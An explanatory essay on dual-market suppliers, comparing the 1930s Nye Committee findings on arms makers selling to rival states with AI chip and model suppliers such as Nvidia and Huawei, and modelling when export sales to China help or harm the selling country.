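# AI suppliers that sell to rival states, and the record of the arms trade

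## The Nye Committee, AI suppliers and rival customers

A dual-market supplier is a firm that sells goods that affect military strength both to its own country (or its allies) and to a state that its country considers a rival. Arms makers have long worked this way. Between the world wars, American aviation companies supplied the US Army while licensing their designs to firms in Germany and Japan. In the 2020s, makers of AI chips and software came into a similar position, with the United States and China as the rivals.

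Governments sort the goods into two classes. Munitions are arms, ammunition and other implements of war, while dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. An AI chip is a dual-use good because the same chip can train a chatbot or sort satellite images for an army, and nobody can tell its use by looking at it.

A government may approve a firm's sales to a rival state because it wants the export earnings or wants the rival to depend on foreign parts. But a firm's interests can conflict with the public's in two ways. The more familiar conflict is with the security goals of the firm's own government, because the firm keeps the revenue from a sale while the whole country bears the loss if the sale strengthens an adversary.

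The other conflict is with the goal of developing AI safely, which means building and using powerful systems without catastrophic accidents, large-scale misuse or a loss of human control. A government may itself neglect this goal if it is racing a rival and wants its suppliers to sell sooner and test less. A firm could then obey every export rule and serve national policy while making AI more dangerous. A firm may also refuse, on safety grounds, a sale that its government would welcome. Compliance with the law is therefore decent evidence about the security conflict but poor evidence about the safety one.

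The arms trade had a rough counterpart to this pair. US senators who investigated it in the 1930s measured the companies against both national policy and peace. Parts of their own government worked against peace as a goal. The War Department, for instance, opposed the arms embargo that President Hoover supported in 1932–33. The parallel is imperfect because arms do their damage when somebody chooses to fire them, whereas an unsafe AI system might harm its buyer and others without anyone intending it.

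### The Senate inquiry of 1934–36

The Senate's Special Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry left an unusually full record of how suppliers that sell to rival states reason in private. Contemporaries called it the Senate Munitions Committee or the Nye Committee, after its chairman, Gerald P. Nye of North Dakota.

The Nye Committee grew out of disappointment with the First World War. By the early 1930s many Americans thought that their country had gained little from the war and that arms makers and bankers had gained a great deal. A 1934 bestseller gave the arms makers a lasting nickname, "merchants of death". By the mid-1930s the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the American Federation of Labor and the Hearst newspapers all accepted some version of the charge, according to *Merchants of Death*, a later essay in The American Conservative. The Boston Public Library's *Historic Congressional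 Committee Hearings and Reports* recounts that Dorothy Detzer, a pacifist who worked for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, helped persuade Nye to start an investigation. The Senate created the committee on 12 April 1934. *Time* reported that the senators were acting on a popular theory that weapons manufacturers stir up wars to create customers.

The Senate Munitions Committee's founding resolution, quoted in the committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), was worded a little more cautiously. It called the commercial motive "an inevitable factor" in national defence and one "often believed" to stimulate wars. It also directed the committee to consider whether the state should have a monopoly on arms manufacture.

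Seven senators sat on the Nye Committee. Four were Democrats: Walter George of Georgia, Bennett Champ Clark of Missouri, Homer Bone of Washington and James Pope of Idaho. The Republicans were Nye, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan and Warren Barbour of New Jersey. Although the Democrats controlled the Senate, they gave the chair to Nye. Stephen Raushenbush, the committee's secretary, ran the staff.

Between September 1934 and February 1936 the committee held 93 hearings, by the National Archives' count, on the munitions industry, bidding for naval shipbuilding contracts, war profits, and the events that led the United States into the First World War. Its published hearings and reports come to almost 20,000 pages. It published its conclusions as Senate Report 944, in seven parts, which libraries catalogue as the Senate Munitions Committee's *Munitions industry* (1935).

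| Part | Subject | Date of the Senate's printing order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Naval shipbuilding | 24 June 1935 |
| 2 | Wartime taxation and price control | 20 August 1935 |
| 3 | Activities and sales of munitions companies | 20 April 1936 |
| 4 | War Department bills on industrial mobilisation | 2 June 1936 |
| 5 | Existing legislation | 5 June 1936 |
| 6 | Adequacy of existing legislation (supplement) | 16 June 1936 |
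| 7 | Government manufacture of munitions | 19 June 1936 |

Part 3 bears most directly on rival customers. The Press Association's *Munition Makers*, a cable that the New Zealand Herald printed that April, summarized its findings as six charges. The first five were that companies bribed foreign officials almost as a matter of course, obstructed disarmament, frightened countries into buying by playing one against another, had gained undue influence in the War, Navy and Commerce Departments, and sometimes put commercial interest ahead of national policy. The sixth was that nobody had established effective control over the making of poison gas and high explosives.

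All seven members agreed on these findings but split four to three, across party lines, over the remedy. Nye, Clark, Pope and Bone wanted the government to own enough plant to make most of its own warships, guns and ammunition, while George, Vandenberg and Barbour preferred strict regulation. The split makes the unanimity on the findings more impressive, because the senators who opposed nationalisation had good reason to resist findings that would help the case for it.

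The Nye Committee's findings (1936) were also more measured than its reputation suggests. The committee conceded that its evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started wars. It accepted that foreign competitors had often set the level of bribery, and that the heads of American companies were in some cases apparently unaware of what their agents did.

### The committee as a source

The committee's best evidence is the documents it obtained, by subpoena and other means, from munitions companies, shipyards, banks and government departments. The Treasury also gave it information from tax returns. The company letters are valuable because executives and salesmen wrote them to one another without expecting a senator to read them. The committee could then question the same people under oath. More than 200 witnesses appeared, among them J. P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont, according to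 *Merchants of Death*, a short account by the U.S. Senate's historians.

The Navy had never examined the costs or profits of the private yards that built its ships, and the committee's figures, it reported, "were all news" to it. When the government sued Bethlehem Steel over its wartime shipbuilding contracts, the court's special master took notice of the committee's evidence on peacetime profits, which ran as high as 36.9 percent on one cruiser. He found that Bethlehem's wartime profits of about 22 percent were lower than that, and that the company had committed no fraud. This was not what the senators had hoped for, but it suggests that outsiders took the numbers seriously.

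The Senate Munitions Committee admitted that it lacked the staff to check peacetime profits contract by contract, and it printed several companies' own figures without verifying them. Some findings, including one that excessive arms sales helped cause defaults on South American bonds, rested on official documents that the committee kept out of the record, so readers of the printed volumes cannot check them. The committee also could not compel European firms to testify. It repeated a claim made in the French parliament that the Czech arms maker Skoda had financed Hitler's rise, but left the matter for European commissions to investigate.

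The letters also need careful reading, because an agent writing to his employer has a reason to exaggerate his own influence. The shipbuilders' representative at the Geneva naval conference of 1927 may have done so when he claimed credit for its failure. The letters are good evidence of what suppliers wanted and how they pursued it, but weaker evidence of effects, such as whether a particular sale brought a war closer. And since the committee chose which companies to investigate and which papers to print, the letters cannot show how common any practice was across the industry.

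Nye, the committee's chairman, began with a conclusion, promising that the inquiry would show war to be "a matter of profit for the few". Wayne Cole, a historian whose essay on Nye appears in Schacht's *Three Faces of Midwestern Isolationism* (1981), traces this conviction to Nye's farm-state politics, which already cast eastern bankers and manufacturers as exploiters of the farmer. Cole adds that the neutrality laws Nye favoured placed direct burdens on urban industry, shipping and finance, and hardly any on farmers. But in January 1935 Nye said that nothing had astonished him so much as discovering that governments, including his own, had been promoting the arms makers. He had expected to find the arms makers driving the governments.

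Nye's worst mistake concerned Woodrow Wilson, the Democratic president who had taken the country into the war. In January 1936 Nye said Wilson had "falsified" when he told senators in 1919 what he knew of the Allies' secret treaties. Wilson's old supporters were furious. Carter Glass of Virginia, chairman of the Senate committee that controlled spending, pounded his desk until his knuckles bled. Time's *National Affairs* reported that senators who had found Nye's committee nearly out of money vowed not to give it another dollar. The Senate then cut off the committee's funds.

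The row probably did little damage to the evidence on arms sales. The arms hearings had begun in September 1934, and the committee was still taking testimony about machine guns and surplus weapons in mid-February 1936, after the row. It issued five of the seven parts of its report after that. The inquiry into why the country went to war in 1917 seems more likely to have suffered, since it had caused the row.

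Later events damaged the committee's reputation more than they discredited its evidence. Its work encouraged the neutrality acts of the mid-1930s, which Congress had largely repealed by the time the United States entered the Second World War. Nye was addressing an isolationist rally in Pittsburgh on 7 December 1941 when a reporter handed him a note about the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the attack, it was easy to remember the inquiry as an isolationist's mistake.

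Historians have since been kinder to the committee. The title of John Wiltz's history of the inquiry, *In search of peace* (1963), links it with the hope of preventing war and not simply with isolationism. Matthew Coulter's *The Senate munitions inquiry of the 1930s* (1997) defended the committee more fully. Coulter argued that the inquiry "did not belong to Senator Nye", in the words of a review in the Journal of American History, and that with occasional lapses the committee's analysis was more sophisticated than any simple merchants-of-death theory. He also played down the link with isolationism. Another reviewer, the historian Robert Divine, credited Coulter with showing that the committee had analysed what people later called the military-industrial complex. David Shorten's *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* holds that the committee was concerned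 mainly with arms makers' part in South American wars and in German rearmament, and only secondarily with American entry into the First World War in 1917. If he is right, people remember the weakest part of the inquiry and neglect the part about selling to rivals.

A British royal commission that sat in the same years partly supported the American findings. In October 1936 it unanimously recommended more state control over the arms industry. Jacobin's *Congress Must Investigate War Profiteers Once Again* (2026) calls for a new inquiry, modelled on Nye's, into today's large Pentagon contractors.

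### The AI suppliers and the export licence

The Nye Committee found that almost none of the American munitions companies made only military goods. Several of the Army's and Navy's largest suppliers, such as General Electric, General Motors and the chemical company du Pont, sold mostly to civilians. AI suppliers are similar in this respect, but their goods can change use more quickly. A chemical works needed new orders and often new equipment to switch from civilian products to explosives, while an AI chip only needs different software.

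The suppliers are either chip designers or model providers. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the processors that most large AI systems run on, and manufacturers in Taiwan make most of these chips. Their biggest customers are American cloud and internet companies, but both firms have also sold to Chinese ones, at times in weakened versions designed to comply with American export rules, so they are fully dual-market suppliers. Huawei, a Chinese company that Washington has restricted since 2019, designs competing chips and sells them mainly inside China. It matters here chiefly because it might fill orders that American firms refuse or are barred from taking.

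Model providers sell the trained systems. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable models on computers they own or rent and charge customers for access over the internet. They do not officially offer that access in mainland China, a possible second market. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so American companies can use these models without the developers deciding to sell to them. Some firms play more than one role. Google also designs its own chips, and Alibaba buys chips, builds models and rents out computing power.

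A government's main tool for controlling such trade is the export licence, which is permission to ship a controlled good to a named destination or buyer. The exporter states what it wants to send, to whom and for what use. Officials approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a limit on quantity or a ban on resale. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use goods, and the State Department licenses most munitions. The United States already licensed arms exports in Nye's time, when a 1935 neutrality law gave that power to a new munitions board.

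Whether a licence is granted depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant can show grounds for an exception. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits against set conditions. Officials can therefore refuse a sale one year and approve the sale of the same chip to the same buyer in another, under the same law. Licences also suit chips better than models, because a chip has to cross a border to reach a foreign customer. A customer abroad can use a model over a network without the model crossing a border, and once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no shipment left to license.

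## Why a sale can pay the supplier and cost its country

Governments license exports because a firm, left to itself, will make some sales that leave its country worse off. Even a loyal firm can do this, because the harm doesn't appear in its accounts. Economists call such an effect an externality. A security externality is a gain or loss in national security that falls on the public rather than the firm.

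Arms makers have long argued that if they turn down an order, somebody else will fill it, and sometimes they are right. The Nye Committee conceded something similar about bribery, accepting that foreign competitors had often set the level. The replacement share is the fraction of a refused sale that another supplier would fill, and much of the argument about selling AI chips to China is about how large it is.

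### A small model of the sale

Let P be the supplier's profit on an order, and let S be the security harm the sale would do to its country if the rival could get the good nowhere else. Let r be the replacement share, a number between 0 and 1. The supplier gains from the sale whenever P is above zero.

The country gains P too, assuming that its own citizens own the firm, and perhaps a further benefit B if the revenue pays for research at home. Against this it must set the harm that the sale adds. If the country refuses, the rival still obtains a fraction r of the goods elsewhere, so the country suffers r × S anyway. The sale therefore adds only the remainder, and the country comes out ahead only if

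P + B > (1 − r) × S

As an illustration, suppose a rival orders $10 billion of chips, the supplier makes a $6 billion profit, the harm would be $20 billion if the rival had no other source, and B is zero.

| Replacement share r | Harm the sale adds | Supplier's gain | Country's net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | $16 billion | $6 billion | −$10 billion |
| 0.7 | $6 billion | $6 billion | 0 |
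| 0.8 | $4 billion | $6 billion | +$2 billion |

The supplier earns the same $6 billion in every row, so it has no commercial reason to find out the true r. It does have a good reason to tell officials that r is high.

The break-even replacement share is 1 − (P + B)/S. A $2 billion benefit to home research would lower it from 0.7 to 0.6, while harm of $60 billion instead of $20 billion would raise it from 0.7 to 0.9. If the harm were below $6 billion, the country would gain from the sale at any value of r. Accountants can measure P and analysts can estimate r within limits, but S, the harm, is mostly a judgement about future conflicts, so two people who agree on every fact about the chip market can still disagree about a sale.

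A profit of $6 billion on $10 billion of chips is plausible, since Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The benefit to home research is less plausible, at least for Nvidia. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter, about three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, so it would be unlikely to cut research because it lost one order. The firm may also lose less than the full profit by refusing the sale, because a supplier with more orders than it can fill can offer some of the refused goods, or the factory capacity used to make them, to other customers.

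If extra chips lead laboratories in either country to train stronger AI systems with less testing, the expected harm from accidents should also be counted with S. Accidents would hurt people in both countries, so a government that counts only its own citizens' losses will underestimate that harm.

### Refusals that raise the replacement share

So far r has been fixed, but Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has rested much of his case on the claim that, in the model's terms, refusing a sale today raises r in later years. He has long argued that shutting China out would deprive American companies of revenue and encourage Chinese competitors to build their own alternatives (Ng, 2026, *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?*).

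Suppose the rival wants the same $10 billion order every year for five years. If the country sells, it loses $14 billion a year, the $20 billion of harm less the $6 billion of profit. If it refuses, it loses r × $20 billion each year, and r rises by 0.2 a year as the rival's own industry grows.

| Year | r after refusals | Cost of refusing | Cost of selling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | $4 billion | $14 billion |
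| 2 | 0.4 | $8 billion | $14 billion |
| 3 | 0.6 | $12 billion | $14 billion |
| 4 | 0.8 | $16 billion | $14 billion |
| 5 | 1.0 | $20 billion | $14 billion |
| Total | | $60 billion | $70 billion |

Refusing is the worse choice from the fourth year on, but it still comes out $10 billion ahead over the five years. If r stayed at 1, selling would overtake it in total in the seventh year. If the rival's industry grew faster, with r at 0.6 in the second year, 0.9 in the third and 1 after that, refusing would cost $74 billion over the five years and selling would pull ahead sooner. Huang can therefore be right that refusals raise r but wrong about the policy, depending on how fast r rises and how much the early years matter. Many people in AI think the next few years matter a great deal.

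The table also favours selling because it assumes that a rival who can buy the goods will not build its own industry. A rival that distrusts its foreign supplier may build one anyway. In that case r rises whether or not the country sells, so the rise should not be counted against refusing. The country then does best to refuse while r is below 0.7 and to sell afterwards.

Supporters of sales sometimes add, with some reason, that the country can cut off a dependent rival in a crisis. But this helps only if the country is willing to do it, and a rival that expects to be cut off has a strong reason to end its dependence.

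### Two suppliers waiting for each other

When several countries can supply the same good, r depends on what the other suppliers decide. Economists have studied this problem a good deal in the arms trade. Paul Levine and Ron Smith's *The Arms Trade and Arms Control* (1995) models a small group of supplier states that weigh export earnings against the effects of their weapons on security. María García-Alonso's *Price Competition in a Model of the Arms Trade* (1999) models suppliers that compete on price. Charles Anderton's *Economics of Arms Trade* (1995) surveys the field.

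A simpler version uses the same numbers. Suppose two allied countries, A and B, have one supplier each, and each country would suffer the full $20 billion of harm if the rival got the goods. A lone seller earns $6 billion, and two sellers split the order and earn $3 billion each. The table gives each country's result in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B refuses | B sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
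| A refuses | 0, 0 | −20, −14 |
| A sells | −14, −20 | −17, −17 |

If B refuses to sell, A does better to refuse as well. If B sells, the harm occurs whatever A does, so A does better to sell and take its $3 billion. Each government would refuse only if the other did. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and credible information about what the other side is doing can be enough to get both to refuse.

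Now suppose the harm to each country is $5 billion. A country that sells alone then gains $1 billion on balance. Each country does better by selling, whether or not the other does, but if both sell, each ends up $2 billion worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to sell is not enough, because each side gains by breaking it, so the allies need inspection and penalties. The smaller the harm relative to the profit, the harder it is to maintain an export agreement.

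The firms have no dilemma at all, since they do not count the harm. Each one sells if its government lets it.

The main American suppliers of finished AI chips answer to a single licensing authority, so Washington can block sales by both Nvidia and AMD. Huawei is not part of any such bargain, because it wants Chinese customers to have the chips. The allies' problem is further up the supply chain, where Taiwanese, South Korean and other firms make what Huawei needs for its own chips. If one ally keeps selling these inputs, r can rise for everybody.

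### American satellites after 1999

The United States had an earlier test of the replacement argument with commercial satellites. In the 1990s the American makers Hughes and Loral launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After launches failed in 1995 and 1996, the companies' engineers helped review the failures, and congressional investigators concluded that their advice could improve Chinese missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

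American makers then lost market share. Estimates vary with whether they count orders, revenue or exports, but they generally put the American share well above half in the late 1990s and at around half or lower within ten years. European firms already made comparable satellites. Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, offered one that it advertised as free of parts under American export controls, and Chinese operators bought it and launched it on Chinese rockets. American industry groups took this as proof that the rules had given the market to Europe, which would mean that r had been high from the start.

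Others doubted that the rules were the main cause. The telecoms boom collapsed at about the same time, and two satellite-phone companies, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt. European makers had been merging and improving before 1999, and a strong dollar helped them for the first few years afterward. Operators worldwide also order only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can shift market shares.

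European satellite makers had also replaced fewer American parts than it seemed. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American parts maker, settled State Department charges that it had exported controlled components under the wrong classification. Some of those components had ended up in the supposedly unrestricted European satellites. The US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list in 2014 but kept the ban on sending them to China.

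The rules probably did some of the damage, but it seems nobody can say how much. The clearest lesson is that they were too broad. The munitions list applied to buyers in allied countries as well as China, so American firms lost sales that would have done little harm to security.

Chip controls could have the same effect. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), which reported the forecast, added that Nvidia might lose customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

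### How much of a refused chip sale China can replace

The satellite comparison fails because Europe had finished products ready as replacements, whereas China's main substitute for Nvidia chips comes from Huawei, which makes weaker chips and cannot make enough of them.

The most powerful chip Washington has licensed for sale to China is Nvidia's H200. It uses the same processor as the H100, which began shipping in 2022, but has larger and faster memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing supply, calculates that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, and therefore of the H200. The better version of the Ascend 950 comes close to Nvidia's older chips in memory speed.

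Nvidia's software widens the gap in practice. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to about 23 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes this as a gap of roughly 25 times. Even at the favourable end of Epoch's range, Huawei's output would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

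The replacement share, r, depends on how many extra chips Huawei would supply if Nvidia refused an order, compared with the size of that order. It differs from the percentage above because it doesn't depend on Nvidia's sales to the rest of the world. A small maker with idle factories could replace a small order completely, while a larger one already at full capacity could not replace any of it.

Huawei appears to be making as many AI chips as it can. It shelved their worldwide launch because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Epoch AI traces the limit to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Chinese firms built up more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.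 Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Washington refuses an H200 order this year, Huawei probably cannot make many more chips in response, whatever their quality. That puts r close to zero for Chinese-made replacements in 2026.

Huawei's largest sites give the same impression. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They estimated the buildings' power supply from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have filled them. They put the campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee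 and the largest in the world. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Prices support the view that Chinese buyers lack good substitutes. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Rising demand for AI would also push the price up, so the increase can't be attributed to scarce supply alone. But buyers would have little reason to pay triple if an equally good domestic chip were available.

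Replacement is much further along in inference, the work of running a trained model to answer users, than in training. DeepSeek has released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips for live customers (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times carried DeepSeek's claim that its own operations had proved the chips capable of inference at the highest standard (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). DeepSeek has commercial and political reasons to say so, but a company would not serve customers on chips that did not work. So r is probably higher for a chip used for inference than for one used for training, even if the two chips are identical.

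Some of the replacement comes from Nvidia. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules. The cards had a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Chinese laboratories also get banned Nvidia chips through smuggling or use them in data centres abroad. These routes raise r even if Chinese factories make no extra chips.

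### Beijing's import limits and Nvidia's halt

The model assumes that the rival wants to buy, but for much of 2026 the Chinese government did not want its companies to buy in quantity. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, yet about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. Chinese officials had earlier told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors for inference.

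An H200 has about the computing power of an H100, so the stockpile of 600,000 chips has more than two thirds of the computing power of Huawei's whole output for 2026, and more than seven times the capacity at Horinger. Beijing was turning down computing power that its companies badly wanted and its own industry could not supply. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than go on relying on better Nvidia hardware. In the model's terms, China accepted a loss now to raise r later.

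On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed data-centre chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another reprinted Reuters report. Huang had resigned five days earlier over a personal scandal.

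Nvidia appeared to have turned down sales that its government allowed, which a firm in the simple model never does, probably because the profit had shrunk and the political risk had grown. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter. At the company's average margin it would have brought in about $1.8 billion of gross profit, and Beijing's limits made further large deliveries doubtful. Harvey Jones, whom the board had just appointed as Nvidia's first chair, spoke of a world in which "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported. Technopolis News concluded that Nvidia would rather take the loss than keep testing Washington's patience, which is plausible, though Kress did not say so.

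Nvidia earns more from Chinese demand than its licensed sales show, because much of that demand reaches the company through customers in other countries. Critics put the total at up to 20 percent of its revenue. Giving up $2.4 billion a quarter is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia would give up the rest.

The halt may not last either. The board reinstated Huang after 11 days, citing input from senior levels of the American government, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) described the most important question for Chinese technology companies as whether Huang would resume supporting China's AI ambitions.

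### Whether controls built up Chinese rivals

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The main evidence for his view is Huawei's growth. *China's routing of Biden in chip war with US* (2026), a Fox News article reprinted by WFMD, reports that Huawei's chip revenue was heading for $12 billion in 2026 after Beijing responded to the American controls with billions in grants.

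Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade between DeepSeek, which cannot buy the computing power it needs, and Huawei, which has no leading laboratory of its own to prove its chips. DeepSeek's engineers write software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and that software makes the chips more useful to everyone else. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's system by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do this work if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

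Supporters of controls, including the historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War* (2022), reply that China cannot yet replace the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, in one of the stronger versions of this case, argued that 3 million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This broadly matches Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The Council also claimed that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That looks overstated, because it fits Epoch's numbers only if Huawei's foreign and lower-grade memory is left out.

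The two sides are partly talking about different years. In 2026 the supporters of controls have the stronger argument, because Huawei has no spare capacity and its chips are weaker. Huang's argument becomes stronger by 2030. Under Epoch's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei's output would be several times larger than an order of 3 million H200s, and r for chips of that grade could be close to 1. Nvidia would presumably have much better chips to sell by then, so the dispute would start again over those.

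It is still unclear whether the controls caused China's effort to develop its own chips or only sped it up. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who advises China's foreign ministry, told the Straits Times that China would develop its own chips whether Washington tightened or relaxed its rules. He added that tighter controls would strengthen the camp in China that wants to stop buying American. Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports his first claim, since it held back imports that Washington had approved. This weakens the argument that selling keeps China dependent. The controls may still be partly responsible, because the restrictions that began in 2022 may well have added to Beijing's distrust, and a later offer to sell would not undo that.

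The controls have also had the opposite effect on r. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. American controls keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and without them Huawei's manufacturing partner cannot match TSMC. Refusing to sell finished chips gave Huawei customers, but refusing to sell the machines and memory limited how many it could serve. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the same newspaper that more determination in China would not close the gap quickly. A government that banned the chips but allowed sales of the machines and memory would sooner face the stronger rival that Huang warns of.

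## How selling to one side raises demand on the other

A government decides whether to refuse a sale after a buyer has placed an order, but arms salesmen between the wars sometimes helped create the orders. They knew that an order from one country could lead its neighbour to order too, and some worked to make sure it did.

In its 1936 findings, the Nye Committee described how a company would sell one state far more arms than it had had before, sometimes after bribing its officials, and how neighbouring governments would then learn of the sale, become alarmed and place bigger orders of their own. The committee thought this could end in "economic strain and collapse or war". Salesmen often spread the news themselves. According to the committee, they constantly told a customer that they had something newer and deadlier to sell, and that the customer's likely enemy was buying it or soon would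 be.

### Submarines for Peru

The committee's longest case began just after the First World War, when Chile acquired what the committee called a considerable battle fleet from the British firm Vickers. This alarmed Brazil, Argentina and Peru. Vickers led the selling in Chile and Argentina, and the Electric Boat Company of Connecticut led it in Peru and Brazil. The Evening Star's *Sale of Armaments* (1934) reported from the hearings that the two firms were allies.

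While discussing how to finance the Peruvian order, Electric Boat's president, Henry Carse, said that the arms could not guarantee Peru a victory, since the other side was much stronger, and "would tend more to bring conflict to a point" than if Peru bought nothing. The company made the sale anyway. The US government, by contrast, withdrew a US Navy offer to sell Peru destroyers because the sale might encourage a war with Chile. Carse had seen the security externality about as clearly as the officials had, but Electric Boat would bear none of the harm.

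Other executives at the company followed the region's politics closely. One passed on the bankers' opinion that Peru had instigated a revolution in Bolivia to gain an ally against Chile. When Peru and Chile resumed diplomatic relations, another complained to his counterpart at Vickers that the State Department had "put the brake on armament orders from Peru".

Salesmanship seems to have played a smaller part in starting the arms race than the committee suggested. The historian Joanna Spear (2023), in *Foreign Policies for Selling Armaments to Latin America*, finds that the region's rivalries gave arms makers many openings but that British firms sold little there between the wars. Chile had ordered its largest new ship, the battleship *Almirante Latorre*, from the British firm Armstrong before 1914. Britain took the ship for its own navy during the war and sold it back in 1920. The Evening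 Star reported that American naval experts blamed the arms race partly on six submarines that Chile got from Britain, but Britain had handed those over in 1917 as part payment for other Chilean ships it had taken.

Peru also wanted submarines before the Electric Boat contract. Augusto Leguía, Peru's president, bought two French ones in 1910, during his first term, as a cheap answer to Chile's stronger fleet. *From Gunboats to Good Neighbors* (Christenson 2013) shows that he made submarines the centre of his naval plans again when he returned to power in 1919. In May 1920 his naval attaché in Washington, Luis Aubry, told an audience in Lima that six submarines and six destroyers would remove eighty percent of the country's vulnerability. The Nye Committee names Electric Boat's agent as Aubry, who seems to be the same man. If so, one of the Peruvian state's main advocates of submarines was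 also paid to sell them, and it is hard to separate Peru's own demand from the company's influence.

*Time* reported in the 1920s, after a conference at Santiago had failed to agree on naval limits, that Chile had built the largest dry dock in South America "in fear of Peru". Buyers in the region also wanted prestige, which *Naval arms race between Argentina, Chile and Brazil (1891-1923)* gives as the reason for their earlier competition.

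### Leticia, the Chaco and Canton

Salesmen had more influence once a quarrel was under way. In 1932 Colombia and Peru fought over Leticia, a small town on the Amazon, and munitions companies kept each government informed of what the other planned to buy. Colt's agent in Peru reported that the Vickers agent, after winning a huge order there, boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile "double the amount, and more modern". This is one salesman's account of a competitor, so it may be exaggerated.

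Bolivia and Paraguay fought over the Chaco, a dry lowland region, from 1932 to 1935. The committee found that when a seller had only a limited number of machine guns, it could force Bolivia to order by warning that Paraguay would get them otherwise. This could work without any earlier sale, because Bolivia would be paying partly to keep the guns from its enemy.

The clearest evidence that a seller intended this effect comes from China, where a recognized government at Nanking faced a rival one at Canton. Boeing's agent sold ten planes to Canton and wrote that Nanking was angry, but that the sale was "quite a stimulant to the sale up here", because Nanking would not want the worse equipment. The company replied that the Canton deal would be worth doing "if for no other reason but for the effect" on Nanking.

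Even so, Boeing had not created Nanking's worry. In 1931 a major in Nanking's aviation bureau told the American vice consul, Reynolds, that Canton had already bought planes from Britain and Germany. Rather than propose a matching order, he wanted Washington to refuse export licences for American planes, which both governments considered the best available.

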